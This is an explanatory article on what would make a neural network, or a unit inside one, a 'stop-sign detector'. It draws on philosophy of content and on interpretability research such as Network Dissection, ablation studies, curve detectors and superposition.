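# Do Deep Networks Have the Concepts People Attribute to Them? The Stop-Sign Detector Question

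## What is the stop-sign detector question?

The stop-sign detector question is the question of what would make it true that a trained neural network, or some part of one, detects stop signs. It belongs to both philosophy, where people have long argued over how a word or a brain state comes to be about anything, and neural network research, where researchers routinely describe a unit as a detector of edges, faces or road signs. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever gave the question its present form in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a book about whether philosophers' theories of meaning for human speakers can be adapted to AI systems.

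StopSignDetector is an imagined network trained on labelled photographs and intended for use with a car's camera. When it reaches a certain output state, a red light blinks, which its makers intend to mean "stop sign". Suppose a perverse programmer declares that the blink means "giraffe" but changes no code. The light still blinks for the same pictures as before and stays dark for pictures of giraffes. Few people would accept that StopSignDetector has become a giraffe detector. But if a declaration cannot make the blink mean "giraffe", it is hard to see how a declaration alone could have made it mean "stop sign". Cappelen and Dever use the case to show that what a system's builders say its signals mean does not settle what they mean.

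The stop-sign question comes from a longer version about SkinVision, an application that assesses photographs of skin for signs of cancer. The stop-sign version has the advantage that the output is a red light, which doesn't come with a meaning that English speakers have already given it. A printed English sentence does, so it can seem that nothing remains to explain.

The giraffe case shows only that one person's announcement isn't enough to change what the blink means when the blink has an established use and the machinery stays the same. People do sometimes fix a signal's meaning by agreement, as when a ship's crew decides that two flashes stand for fog. The case is also compatible with views on which history, surroundings or a community of users help determine what the blink is about. Cappelen and Dever defend a view of this kind, which philosophers call externalism.

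### Inside a small classifier

Early programs for recognising traffic signs did not raise this puzzle. They mostly picked out particular colours or shapes, according to *Vision-Based Lane Following and Traffic Sign Recognition for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An engineer could open such a program and point to the lines of code that tested for red or for a certain outline. Convolutional neural networks, which have since become the leading approach, contain no such lines.

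What they do contain is easiest to follow in a small one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the full layout of a classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. Each picture enters as a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network then transforms these numbers in stages, called layers, and each layer consists of units that compute new numbers from those of the layer before. A typical unit does this:

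a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the unit's weights, b is a constant, and a is the unit's activation. If the weighted sum is negative, the unit outputs zero. A high input value pushes the activation up if its weight is large and positive, and down if its weight is negative.

The first layer of the traffic-sign network has 16 filters, also known as channels. Each filter has 27 weights (nine pixels times three colours) and applies them at every position in the picture, producing a map of how well each part of the picture matches its pattern of weights. Averaging over blocks of four neighbouring values shrinks the maps. A second layer applies 32 filters to these maps in the same way, and another round of averaging leaves 2,048 numbers. Each of 128 further units takes a weighted sum of all 2,048. The final layer has 43 output units, one for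 each class of sign, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. StopSignDetector could be built from these parts by wiring up a red light that blinks whenever the stop-sign score is the highest.

Training, rather than an engineer, sets the network's roughly 273,000 adjustable weights, which start out more or less random. A training program feeds in a photograph that people have already labeled, compares the network's scores with the label, and computes a single number, the loss, which is higher the worse the match. It then calculates for each weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the helpful direction, and goes on to other photographs. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), a network of similar size went through 3,509 photographs of 16 kinds of American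 sign thirty times, in batches of 128, which comes to a little over 800 rounds of adjustment. It then correctly classified 98.69% of 1,148 other photographs, and all 40 of the stop signs on which the researchers tested it. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) reports that published accuracies on the German benchmark had reached 99.46% by 2012 and 99.91% by 2023.

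No one gives the network a definition of a stop sign during training. Each label only marks which output score should be highest. Using any property of the images that helps separate one class from the rest will lower the loss, whether that property is the red paint, the eight-sided outline, the white letters, or a statistical pattern in the pixels that English has no word for. Cappelen and Dever use the name "property S" for whatever structural property of images the trained network responds to. Property S coincides with the presence of a stop sign in all or nearly all of the training photographs, but it may not do so elsewhere, so one can argue that the network never detected stop signs at all.

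### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state or part that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the roads is the content. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of certain neurons. In the traffic-sign network, it might be the activation of one of the 128 units, or a pattern across many of them, and its content, if it has one, would be something in front of the camera.

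Researchers often blur this distinction, though it sounds obvious. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for people who study the insides of AI models, traces the confusion to the word "feature". In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues used the word both for things inside the network that weights connect and for things in the picture that neurons recognise, such as a dog's head. Both uses are natural, but a reader who mixes them up can conclude that finding an active part of the network also reveals what it stands for.

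Suppose that one of 128 units in a network is strongly active for nearly every photograph of a stop sign and for few others. That makes the unit a candidate vehicle, meaning a state that may carry a representation, but leaves its content unclear. The unit might represent stop signs, red octagons, or red areas with white marks in the middle, and these possibilities would be almost impossible to tell apart using ordinary photographs of roads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as explaining what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The paper leaves open whether the answer lies in the inputs that activate a state, the behaviour it leads to, the examples used in training, or its relations to other states inside the network.

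The choice among the candidates matters because a unit's content determines whether its activity is correct. If the unit's content is stop signs, responding to a red octagonal tabletop is a misrepresentation, but if its content is red octagons, the same response is accurate. The unit's arithmetic is the same under both descriptions.

Mścisławski (2022), reviewing Cappelen and Dever's book in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, complains that they never explain what they mean by "content". The complaint is fair, but a modest working definition is enough for stop signs. Williams and colleagues describe content as the condition outside the system that a vehicle represents. This condition bears on the system's task and makes sense of how its internal states affect one another. Using the word this way does not imply that the network understands, experiences or believes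 anything.

### Output, inner part and concept

People who disagree about whether a network detects stop signs are often answering different questions. One is whether the network's output is about stop signs, giraffes, or nothing. Another is what some inner part, such as a single filter in the second layer, represents. A third is whether the content of the output or of the inner part matches a person's concept of a stop sign.

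Cappelen and Dever focus mainly on outputs, which they acknowledge as a limitation of their book. Nikhil Mahant's review describes the book's task as explaining how the outputs of AI systems come to have the contents they seem to have. Much of the talk of "detectors", however, comes from researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, and they mostly study the networks' inner parts. The book's arguments and these researchers' findings therefore do not automatically bear on each other.

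A network's output and its individual units can differ in whether they represent stop signs. In the traffic-sign network, the stop-sign score is a weighted sum over 128 units. Each unit might respond only to a fragment, such as a slanted edge or a patch of red in the upper half of the picture, so that only the sum tracks stop signs. The output could then be about stop signs even though no single unit is. Conversely, a network whose only output is a brake command might contain a unit that represents stop signs, even though the output is an instruction and doesn't describe anything.

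A network's output, or one of its inner parts, can be about stop signs without the network having the human concept of a stop sign. On most accounts, the sound of a smoke alarm is about smoke, yet nobody credits the alarm with a concept of smoke. A person who has the concept of a stop sign knows that drivers must halt at one, and can recognise a sign lying in the back of a repair van as a stop sign even though no driver has to obey it there. But "matching a human concept" can also mean something weaker, that the network and the person would group the same things together. A classifier might do this without any knowledge of traffic law, and much of the experimental work on networks is relevant to this weaker reading.

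*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much research can establish about a network's inner parts without addressing what they represent. The method switches off the network's 48 filters one at a time. A filter stays off if the score for the correct sign remains within a set tolerance of its original value, and is switched back on if it does not. The remaining filters form a circuit, a group of connected parts that together carry out a computation. For sets of three photographs of the same kind of sign, the circuits kept about 30 of the 48 filters on average, and the researchers could prove that the score would stay within tolerance under any sufficiently tiny change to the pixels. This shows which filters were enough to preserve the score on those pictures, but not what any of the 30 represents, or whether each of them represents anything.

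What a network's output means and what its inner parts represent are separate questions, but much of the evidence about them is the same. Williams and colleagues object to treating the study of behaviour and the study of mechanisms as rivals, since researchers usually find out what a part does by interfering with it and observing what happens to the output.

### What depends on the label

People who buy a "stop-sign detector" rely on the name to predict what it will do on roads where nobody has tested it. The driver, or the software that controls the car, treats a blinking light as a sign that there is a stop sign ahead and a dark light as a sign that there is none. The network's accuracy figures only partly support these conclusions, because they are usually measured on pictures from the same collection as the training photographs, and a car will meet scenes that the collection does not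 cover.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often slight to human eyes, chosen to alter a network's output. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested such changes on real road signs, using a small classifier that was right on 91% of its test images. It classified every unaltered sign in their trials correctly. When they attached black and white stickers to a stop sign in a computed pattern, it classified the sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in every picture they took from a fixed position. The stickers were easy to see but would probably have passed for graffiti. Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs partly because signs matter for traffic safety, and partly because an attacker can reach a sign without access to a car's computer.

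A car that misses a stop sign can drive into crossing traffic, and one that detects a sign where there is none can brake in front of the vehicle behind. But anyone can check for a stop sign by going to the junction and looking. Cappelen and Dever open their book with a system that refuses a person credit, and they also have in mind systems that contribute to medical diagnoses or mark someone as a criminal suspect. A label such as "high risk" is much harder to check by looking, so the people who act on it depend more on it meaning what it appears to mean.

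## What must a part of a network do to count as a stop-sign detector?

Researchers who study neural networks have no agreed standard for the word "detector". Some call a unit a dog detector after looking at the pictures that activate it most. Others first switch the unit off and check whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks for both kinds of evidence. On his definition, a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

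- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

The conditions correspond to two abilities people expect of anyone who has a concept: telling which things fall under it and doing certain tasks with it. A child who has the concept of addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen. By analogy, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve its usual sums without it. Freiesleben uses "represents" in the sense that the letter m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, and he allows for degrees because models rarely represent anything perfectly.

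The stop-sign output of the small traffic-sign classifier meets both conditions almost by construction, because training raises its score for pictures of stop signs and the network could never answer "stop sign" without it. The dispute is about the inner parts, and Freiesleben concludes that single inner units probably do not represent human concepts. Most of the experiments concern airplanes, buses, beds and butterflies, but the same tests would apply to a stop-sign unit.

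### Matching a unit to a labelled object

Network Dissection, a method that David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others introduced in 2017, tests every unit in a layer for coactivation. As Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the method starts from Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

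The researchers run all the pictures through the network and record the activation of each unit k at every position. They then set a threshold T for that unit so that its activation exceeds the threshold at 0.5% of all positions in the collection:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

The unit's map of activations is coarser than the picture, so they enlarge it to the same size and keep only the area where the activation reaches the threshold. Call this area M, and call the area labelled with concept c in the same picture L. The score for the pair is the intersection over union, or IoU, with both counts added up over the pictures x:

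IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The score is the number of pixels that lie in both areas divided by the number that lie in at least one. It is 1 if the areas coincide exactly and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the label of the highest-scoring one.

Freiesleben finds these numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only about 30%, and the researchers do not explain why they chose 0.04 as the cut-off. In ResNet, which ranked as the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The matches are also far from one to one, with up to 37 ResNet units sharing the label "airplane".

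The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit's area and the labelled area are the same size, only about 8% of each has to lie inside the other. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice by noting that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. That is a good reason to accept the cut-off for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but not for deciding whether a particular unit detects airplanes.

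On the other hand, a unit with a low IoU can still match a concept fairly well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to classify scenes, with labels that included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". One of its units matched airplanes with an IoU of just 9.0%. The researchers then used a simple threshold on that unit to sort pictures from ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs, into airplanes and everything else. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on other pictures, was 85.6%.

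The two figures differ partly because IoU falls when a unit's map doesn't match the outline of an object. The airplane unit's map has 14 by 14 positions, which is too coarse to trace a wing. In the 2020 study, a computer program marked the objects in place of human labellers, and the program's average IoU on objects was only 23.4%.

The fixed threshold also distorts the scores, most of all for rare objects. Suppose stop signs cover 1 position in 10,000 in a collection of pictures. The threshold makes every unit's area cover 1 position in 200, fifty times as much. Even a unit that was more active on every patch of stop sign than anywhere else would then score about 0.02 and fail the test.

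Even a unit with a high score can be mislabeled, because the method can assign only the labels it has. Zhou and colleagues report a unit that human raters described as a window detector but that the method matched to the texture "chequered". If a collection has a label for stop signs but none for red octagons, the method will label a unit that responds to red octagons as a stop-sign detector.

### Hits and false alarms

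A driver cares more about whether a detector fires when, and only when, a stop sign is present than about whether it traces the sign's outline. A unit's hit rate is the share of pictures with a stop sign on which it fires, and its false-alarm rate is the share of pictures without one on which it fires. Even with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, most of the unit's firings can be wrong if few of the pictures contain stop signs.

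Suppose a unit fires on 80% of pictures with a stop sign and 2% of pictures without one, and 1 picture in 200 contains a stop sign. Among 20,000 pictures, the unit fires on 80 of the 100 that contain a stop sign and 398 of the 19,900 that don't, so only about 17% of its firings are correct. If half of the pictures contained a stop sign, about 98% of its firings would be correct. Its balanced accuracy is 89% in both cases, slightly better than the airplane unit's.

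Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units this way in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the 721,536 ImageNet pictures it classified correctly. An earlier study had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed the same kind of object. One AlexNet unit met this standard, since 59 of its top 60 pictures showed Monarch butterflies. But the collection contained 1,241 pictures of Monarchs, so a threshold that includes only the top 60 pictures misses about 95% of them. Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also causes many more false alarms, and 72 of the Monarch pictures did not activate the unit at all.

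For each unit, Gale and colleagues also looked for the class and threshold that gave the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The best unit, which also responded to Monarchs, reached 0.91 out of a possible 1. They write that over 99% of the pictures that activated it above this threshold were not Monarchs. Their other figures imply at most about 98%, because a difference of 0.91 means the false-alarm rate was at most 9%. Either way, the unit was mostly wrong when it fired, as in the stop-sign example, because so few of the pictures (fewer than 2 in 1,000) showed a Monarch.

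They then used 100,000 pictures, 300 of which showed buses, to test 49 units from three network layers that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. On average, buses activated these units more strongly than other pictures did. But no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 pictures that activated it most. In one of the networks, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had none among its top 100. These counts may be slightly too low, because ImageNet gives each picture one main label, and a picture labelled "traffic light" can have a bus in the background.

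Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they grant that how to define the term is partly a matter of words. The strictest standard would require a unit to fire on every member of a category and on nothing else. A more moderate standard would require an activation threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The imagined stop-sign unit has 80 hits and 20 misses, but it fails the moderate standard because it also has 398 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.4% for it to pass.

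The moderate standard is sensible for StopSignDetector's red light, which a driver sees on its own, but it may be too demanding for an inner unit, whose activity the network combines with that of many others. The imagined unit is forty times as likely to fire on a picture with a stop sign as on one without, so when it fires, the odds of a stop sign rise from 1:199 to about 1:5. If a few such units fired together, a stop sign could be almost certain, provided their false alarms fall on different pictures. Gale and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a single inner unit recognises an object by itself, but they don't rule out that a unit provides useful evidence about the object.

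### Switching units off

Coactivation alone cannot show that a network uses a unit. A unit could fire for every stop sign but have outgoing weights that are all zero, in which case removing it would not change the network's answers. To test whether units have a functional role, researchers ablate them (switch them off) and measure how the network's performance changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones that matter most. They studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They measured how selective each unit was with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

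selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / (μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₋ₘₐₓ is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for stop signs and 1 for other signs would score 0.8. The researchers then set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance on test pictures dropped.

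Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095, where 0 means no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

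The study by Morcos and colleagues has two limitations that matter for stop signs. Its selectivity index is a poor guide to whether a unit detects anything. Gale and colleagues show that a unit that responds only to a single picture of a school bus gets a perfect score of 1. More importantly, Morcos and colleagues measured the damage over all classes together, which makes the loss of one class hard to see. If the traffic-sign network misclassified every stop sign but remained perfect on the other 42 kinds, its average accuracy across classes would fall by only 2.3 percentage points.

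*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) shows that removing one unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly lower its accuracy on particular classes. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 percentage points, and also harmed performance on fountains and hot springs. The more selective a unit was for a class, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

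With 365 classes, removing a unit would noticeably hurt performance on some class by chance. But chance would not explain why the classes hurt most match the pictures that activate the unit, as when removing a bed unit hurts recognition of bedrooms. The two ablation studies are therefore compatible, since a selective unit can have almost no effect on a network's average performance and still be important for a few classes.

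Freiesleben remains unconvinced. He puts the typical loss for the affected class at about 8% and regards the waterfall unit as an extreme case. He also suspects that ResNet would recognise airplanes almost as well without any of its 37 airplane units.

An experiment in which Bau and colleagues removed units in groups gives a reason to be less sure of that prediction. They used a network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer and tested how well it could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training pictures, then removed groups of units according to that ranking and tested the network on new pictures.

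| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers repeated the experiment for each of the 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. So accuracy on any given scene depends mostly on a small group of units.

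This is good evidence that inner units have specific effects on the network's answers, but weaker evidence that any of them represents the concept in its label. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units because the network depended on them to recognize ski resorts, regardless of what the units responded to, and the network's task was to name scenes, not objects. To show that the snow unit represents snow, one would also want evidence that removing it makes the network worse at recognizing other snowy scenes but not beaches or kitchens.

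### When removal misleads

Removing a unit can have little effect even if the unit contributes to every correct answer. Suppose that ten units each add 1 point to the stop-sign score when a stop sign is present, and that the runner-up, "no entry", gets 6 points. With one unit removed, "stop sign" still wins 9 to 6, and the answer changes only once five are gone. Someone who removed the ten units one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, would never see the answer change. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this kind of redundancy as a reason single-unit ablations can mislead.

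Ordinary training methods can encourage redundancy. One common technique, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the same information to several units.

Other parts of a network can also change their activity when researchers remove a unit. Suppose unit A has a negative weight to unit B and normally keeps B inactive when a stop sign is present. Removing A activates B, which may then contribute much of what A contributed to the stop-sign score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such self-repair in language models. After researchers remove attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, later components partly make up for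 the loss, more for some inputs than for others.

Ablation can also overstate a unit's importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) stresses that the rest of the network was trained with the unit present. Suddenly removing the unit can therefore disturb later layers in ways that have little to do with what it responded to. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The immediate breakdown therefore does not show that singing requires the region.

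The results also depend on how a unit is switched off. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average value did more damage than replacing it with zero.

Leavitt and Morcos changed how networks were trained instead of ablating units. They added a loss term that penalised units for being selective for a class, then compared the resulting networks with ordinary ones. Freiesleben reports that discouraging selectivity could improve performance, while encouraging it made performance worse. This shows that a network can recognise objects well without selective units, though a network that has them may still rely on them.

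### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a large and reliable ablation effect is not enough to show that a component is a detector. Hu and colleagues distinguish between a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role, which is the particular operation it performs. Ablation can establish relevance without identifying the role, because removing components with different roles can cause the same drop in performance.

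Suppose that removing a unit from the traffic-sign network makes the network miss most stop signs. The unit might respond to stop signs. It might respond to any large area of red, which helps because stop signs are red. It might lower the score for "no entry", so that without it the network labels stop signs "no entry". Or it might increase the contrast of every picture, and stop signs might happen to be the class most affected by its removal. In all four cases the unit is causally relevant to recognising stop signs, but people would want to call it a stop-sign detector only in the first.

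Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting where its effect will appear, which later quantities will change and which will stay roughly the same. In the example, under the red-area hypothesis, removing the unit should also impair recognition of other red signs. Under the contrast hypothesis, removal should do some damage to nearly all 43 classes. If the unit only suppresses the "no entry" score, removing it should raise that score and leave the stop-sign score unchanged. Researchers can also force the unit to be active on a picture of an empty road. If it signals the presence of a stop sign, the stop-sign score should rise and the scores for other red signs should not.

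Bau and colleagues ran experiments close to this ideal on a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. When the researchers forced 20 door units to be active, doors of a fitting size and style appeared on buildings, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

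These effects are specific enough to rule out many other accounts of what the units do. But the units are not detectors, because they help produce the picture instead of responding to it. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other parts of the network must also help draw trees.

### The case of curve detectors

The most thorough case for calling inner units detectors concerns something much simpler than a stop sign. InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, has a family of ten units in one of its early layers that appear to respond to curved lines. Each unit prefers curves in a particular orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give seven lines of evidence that these units really detect curves:

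1. **Feature visualisation.** A program adjusts an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. For these units the result is a curve, though researchers disagree about how far such images can be trusted.
2. **Dataset examples.** The ImageNet pictures that activate a unit strongly contain curves in its preferred orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves.
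3. **Synthetic examples.** Artificial drawings of curves activate the unit if the orientation is right, whatever the background. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. **Joint tuning.** As a picture rotates, one unit gradually falls silent and the unit for the next orientation becomes active.
5. **Implementation.** The weights leading into the unit form an intelligible procedure for finding curves.
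6. **Use.** Later units that receive the curve detectors' output respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.
7. **A handmade copy.** People who understand the procedure can set the weights by hand and obtain units that behave much like the originals.

The evidence from the weights sets this case apart. The curve units get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier unit to each later one. The weights along an arc in this grid are large and positive when the two units are tuned to similar orientations, and negative when they are tuned to opposite ones. So the later unit's weighted sum is high when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one, and low when they bend the wrong way. For later units tuned to other orientations, the pattern is rotated to match.

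*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt this procedure in an artificial network with handmade weights. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the natural ones.

No collection of test pictures can rule out that a unit also responds to something nobody thought to include, but reading its weights can help. InceptionV1, for example, has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and tests using only pictures of cats would miss its response to cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The incoming weights of the curve units showed no sign of a second trigger, although Olah and colleagues say they did not understand the purpose of many small weights. They rule out only frequent or strong responses to something else.

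*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of the ten units in more detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong orientation and unrelated pictures, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Many of the pictures that activated the unit most were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers traced which units in the previous layer had contributed to the activation and found that the clock's curved rim was responsible.

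They also drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The unit responded weakly to the angles and more strongly as they became rounder. The best drawings of curves activated it up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

The unit looks less reliable as a curve detector over the whole range of its activity. It is active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and most of the pictures classified as curves activated it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues chose not to plot its hits against its false alarms, because they thought errors in the hand labelling would dominate the result. Instead they weighted each activation by its size, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed.

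They may be right, but this explanation makes the claim harder to refute, because it lets almost any apparent false alarm count as a hit. A single author did all the labelling. So the best-documented detector in the field has never passed the kind of test that Gale and colleagues applied to AlexNet.

The seven lines of evidence do not include ablation either. Olah and colleagues argue that the curve units have a functional role by examining the weights that lead out of them. A circle detector, for instance, receives input from curve units of different orientations, arranged as they would be around a circle. These weights are better evidence of the units' role than a drop in accuracy would be, since they show what later parts of the network do with the units' activity, but they are weaker evidence of how much the network's final answers depend on the units. Freiesleben's condition concerns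 the role of a concept in the prediction, so it is best tested with both outgoing weights and ablations.

### What a stop-sign unit would have to pass

Some of this evidence matters more than the rest for a stop-sign unit. Joint tuning matters little, because stop signs nearly always stand upright and a single unit could cover the usual range of tilt. Even the curve units don't cover every orientation evenly, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that learned combinations of units fill some of the gaps. A handmade copy would be impressive, but we shouldn't require one, since a unit several layers deeper depends on far more weights. Feature visualisation can suggest what a unit responds to, but a picture with red patches and white strokes would fit several hypotheses.

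Synthetic images are essential because the red paint, the eight sides, the word "STOP" and the pole nearly always occur together in photographs of roads. Drawings can separate them, much as the drawn angles separated curves from other shapes with the right orientation. Researchers would need to show the unit blank red octagons, round red signs with the word "STOP", and stop signs in the wrong colour, as well as ordinary stop signs at different distances, in different light and from different sides. Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model to make such pictures for a unit that responds to dog heads at any angle, and the same would be easy for a road sign.

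Researchers should also test a stop-sign unit on a fair sample of ordinary pictures, drawn from the whole range of its activity and containing stop signs about as often as real roads do. The 60 pictures that activate it most would not be enough, as the Monarch unit shows. The sample should include scenes without any road signs, in case something unrelated also activates the unit.

A unit that detects stop signs should have incoming and outgoing weights that fit that role. Its inputs should come from parts of the network that respond to features such as red areas, slanted edges and white strokes, in roughly the arrangement found on a sign. If the inputs from edges were negligible, the unit would be better described as a detector of white marks on red. The unit's output should raise the stop-sign score. Removing the unit, both alone and together with any units that duplicate it, should harm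 recognition of stop signs much more than recognition of other red signs. Forcing it to be active should make the network more likely to answer "stop sign".

There would be much stronger grounds for calling a unit that passed all these tests a detector than for calling any of the bus or butterfly units one. It would still respond to a good photograph of a stop sign on a billboard and to a plastic replica in a toy shop, though neither is a stop sign. Curve detectors do not raise this difficulty, because a drawn curve is still a curve. Neither Freiesleben's conditions nor the tests for curve detectors determine whether the unit is misidentifying the billboard photograph as a stop sign or correctly detecting the look of one.

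## Can the detector be a direction or a learned feature instead of a neuron?

A network may contain a stop-sign detector even if none of its units would pass the tests for one, because a pattern across several units can represent stop signs. Researchers call this distributed coding. Suppose six units in a layer are each either on or off. Together they have 64 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 43 kinds of German traffic sign its own. If the pattern for stop signs were on, off, on, on, off, off, each of the three active units would also be active for many other signs. Someone who examined the units one at a time would find no stop-sign detector, although the whole pattern would identify stop signs perfectly.

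Many real units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026), a single unit in a language model very rarely has a straightforward interpretation.

For these reasons, many researchers now look for directions. A direction assigns a weight v to each of the n units in a layer and combines their activations a into one number:

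s = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

A direction detects stop signs if s is high when and only when a stop sign is present. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A stop-sign direction is guaranteed to exist in the last layer before the output, because the small traffic-sign classifier computes its stop-sign score as a weighted sum over that layer's 128 units. Finding one is informative only in an earlier layer or in a network not trained to name stop signs.

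### More features than dimensions

A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, and directions must be at right angles for each to vary without affecting the rest. In superposition, a network uses more directions than it has units, so some of them overlap.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose their values can be negative, and the network has to keep track of stop signs, traffic lights and pedestrians. It can give each its own direction, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two:

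- stop sign: (0.71, 0.71)
- traffic light: (−0.97, 0.26)
- pedestrian: (0.26, −0.97)

We can read off how strongly one of the three is present by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in its direction and adding the results. For a picture of a stop sign, the stop-sign reading is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 1, and the traffic-light reading is 0.71 × (−0.97) + 0.71 × 0.26, or about −0.5.

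| The picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Stop-sign reading | Traffic-light reading | Pedestrian reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Traffic light | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrian | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Stop sign and traffic light | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

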